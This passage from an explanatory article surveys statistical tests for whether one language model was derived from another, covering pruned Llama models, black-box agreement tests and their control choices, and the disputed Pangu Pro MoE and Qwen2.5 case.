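This test can show which parts of a model survived pruning. The researchers compared each of the 32 blocks of layers in Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) with each of the 28 in Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) and counted results below 0.0001 as matches. If those results behave like p-values, the 896 comparisons would produce about 0.09 false matches on average. The matches identified the blocks that Meta had kept. Within the first block, pruning had cut the feed-forward layer from 14,336 hidden units to 8,192, and the surviving units came from all over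 the original layer. The test also found matching blocks in pruned versions of Llama 2 and in Minitron, a pruned version of Llama 3.1.

### Testing a model through its answers

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compute a p-value for whether a suspect model derives from a possible parent, without access to the weights. They send the suspect, the parent and several control models random prompts that have no obvious continuation, and record only the next token. The controls should be unrelated to the suspect but similar in purpose. The suspect counts as derived if it agrees with the parent significantly more often than with every control.

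Suppose the suspect gives the same token as the parent on 41% of 1,000 prompts and the same token as the closest control on 38%. A z-test comparing the two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual limit of 0.05. With 3,000 prompts and the same percentages, the p-value is about 0.009. When there are many controls, a further correction keeps the overall error rate at 5%.

Unlike Zhu's p-value, this one is the probability of such a large difference in agreement if the suspect really agreed no more with the parent than with the control. An independent model may truly agree more with the supposed parent because both learned from similar text, and with enough prompts that difference will be significant. This happened in a benchmark of 531 small models, where going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of derived models the test found from 56% to 77% but lowered the share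 of its accusations that were correct from 95% to 92%.

The controls matter even more. With only four random controls, fewer than 10% of the accusations in this benchmark were correct, because testing a medical or programming model requires controls that cover the same subject. In a second benchmark of larger general-purpose models, 55% were correct with four controls. With full sets of controls and 3,000 prompts, Nikolić and colleagues report that 90% to 95% of accusations were correct and that the test found 80% to 90% of derived models.

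These results are much better than those of the black-box methods in LeaFBench, but the tasks differ. LeaFBench includes changes to the prompts and answers, while Nikolić and colleagues assume that the operator doesn't try to hide the model's origin. Their main results also don't show pruned models separately from other copies. Pruning could lower agreement with the parent while agreement with the controls stays about the same, which would make a copy harder to detect. Nobody knows yet how large this effect is, so the test offers only limited reassurance to the owner of GPT-3 if someone prunes a copy and hides its origin.

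### What "unrelated" means for language models

As with image classifiers, models that share training data but not weights count as unrelated. *Stemma* (2026), which also tests models through their answers, applies this rule even to models with similar designs, training and performance. Tests that compare weights work well on such models. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same design on the same data, but with different random starts and data orders. Their tests found no clear sign of a relationship after up to 18 billion tokens. *SeedPrints* likewise reports that its method can distinguish models by their random starts. Tests that compare activations or answers work less well, as REEF's false matches show.

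Researchers disagree about whether a distilled model counts as a copy of its teacher. Zhu and colleagues treat a student as independent if it had its own random initialization, so they also treat two students of the same teacher as independent. Most researchers who fingerprint image classifiers count a distilled network as a copy. Comparing weights would not help an owner prove that a competitor trained on its model's outputs, and a high p-value would not rule it out.

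Two models with a common base cause the opposite problem, because the weight tests will correctly identify them as related even if neither developer copied the other. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't tell whether two models share a base or one was derived from the other. An owner who started from a public model would have to show that the suspect model contains something the owner added.

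### Pangu and Qwen

On June 30, 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model that it said it had trained from scratch. Within days, an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward weights for each token, while Qwen2.5-14B uses all of them. HonestAGI suggested that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen by converting it to a mixture-of-experts model and training it further.

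*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares models using the method that LeaFBench calls PDF. The method computes the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's query, key, value and output attention matrices, which gives four curves showing how the spread of the weights changes from the first layer to the last. It rescales each curve to the same average and spread, then correlates it with the other model's corresponding curve. For Pangu and Qwen, the correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models in the comparison scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

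Huawei denied the accusation on July 5, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). HonestAGI had also pointed to a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" (TMTPost, 2025). Huawei replied that it had followed the relevant standards when using other open-source code (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). The notice shows that Huawei reused code, which is common and often permitted, but it is little evidence of where the weights came from. Someone later deleted the analysis from GitHub, according to The Decoder.

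The correlation is suspicious, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Most pairs score well above zero, so independent models' curves clearly share some features. Within the Qwen family, Yoon and colleagues found correlations from about 0.4 to 0.9, which they describe as natural variation among models that share training infrastructure and methods. If some of those pairs reach 0.9, another company's model trained with similar methods might also come close to Qwen. Their paper mentions p-values for the correlations, but a standard p-value treats each layer as a separate observation. The curves are smooth enough for the method to fill in missing layers by interpolation, so neighbouring layers are not independent and such p-values would be too small. They also don't measure the probability that two separately trained models would look this similar.

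Later tests of the method had mixed results. In LeaFBench, it detected 99.2% of derived models at a false alarm rate of 1%. Zeng and colleagues tested it on harder cases, and it detected eight of ten upcycled models but only three of ten that had undergone long further training. At least one unrelated pair in that experiment therefore scored as high as seven of the ten heavily retrained copies. Zeng and colleagues warn that simple statistics of this kind may produce false positives.

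Shao and colleagues cite a second analysis that suggests a link to Qwen. It uses MDIR, which looks for the exact transformation between two sets of weights and computes a p-value for the match. Such evidence would be harder to explain by a shared recipe than the four similar curves are. AWM would also be a better test than the curves, since it detected all ten upcycled models without a false alarm. Outsiders can run it because Huawei released the weights.

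Zhu and colleagues compared Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, with Llama 2-70B and got a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for their software to represent. But for two other models of the same design, the p-values were 0.571 and 0.539.
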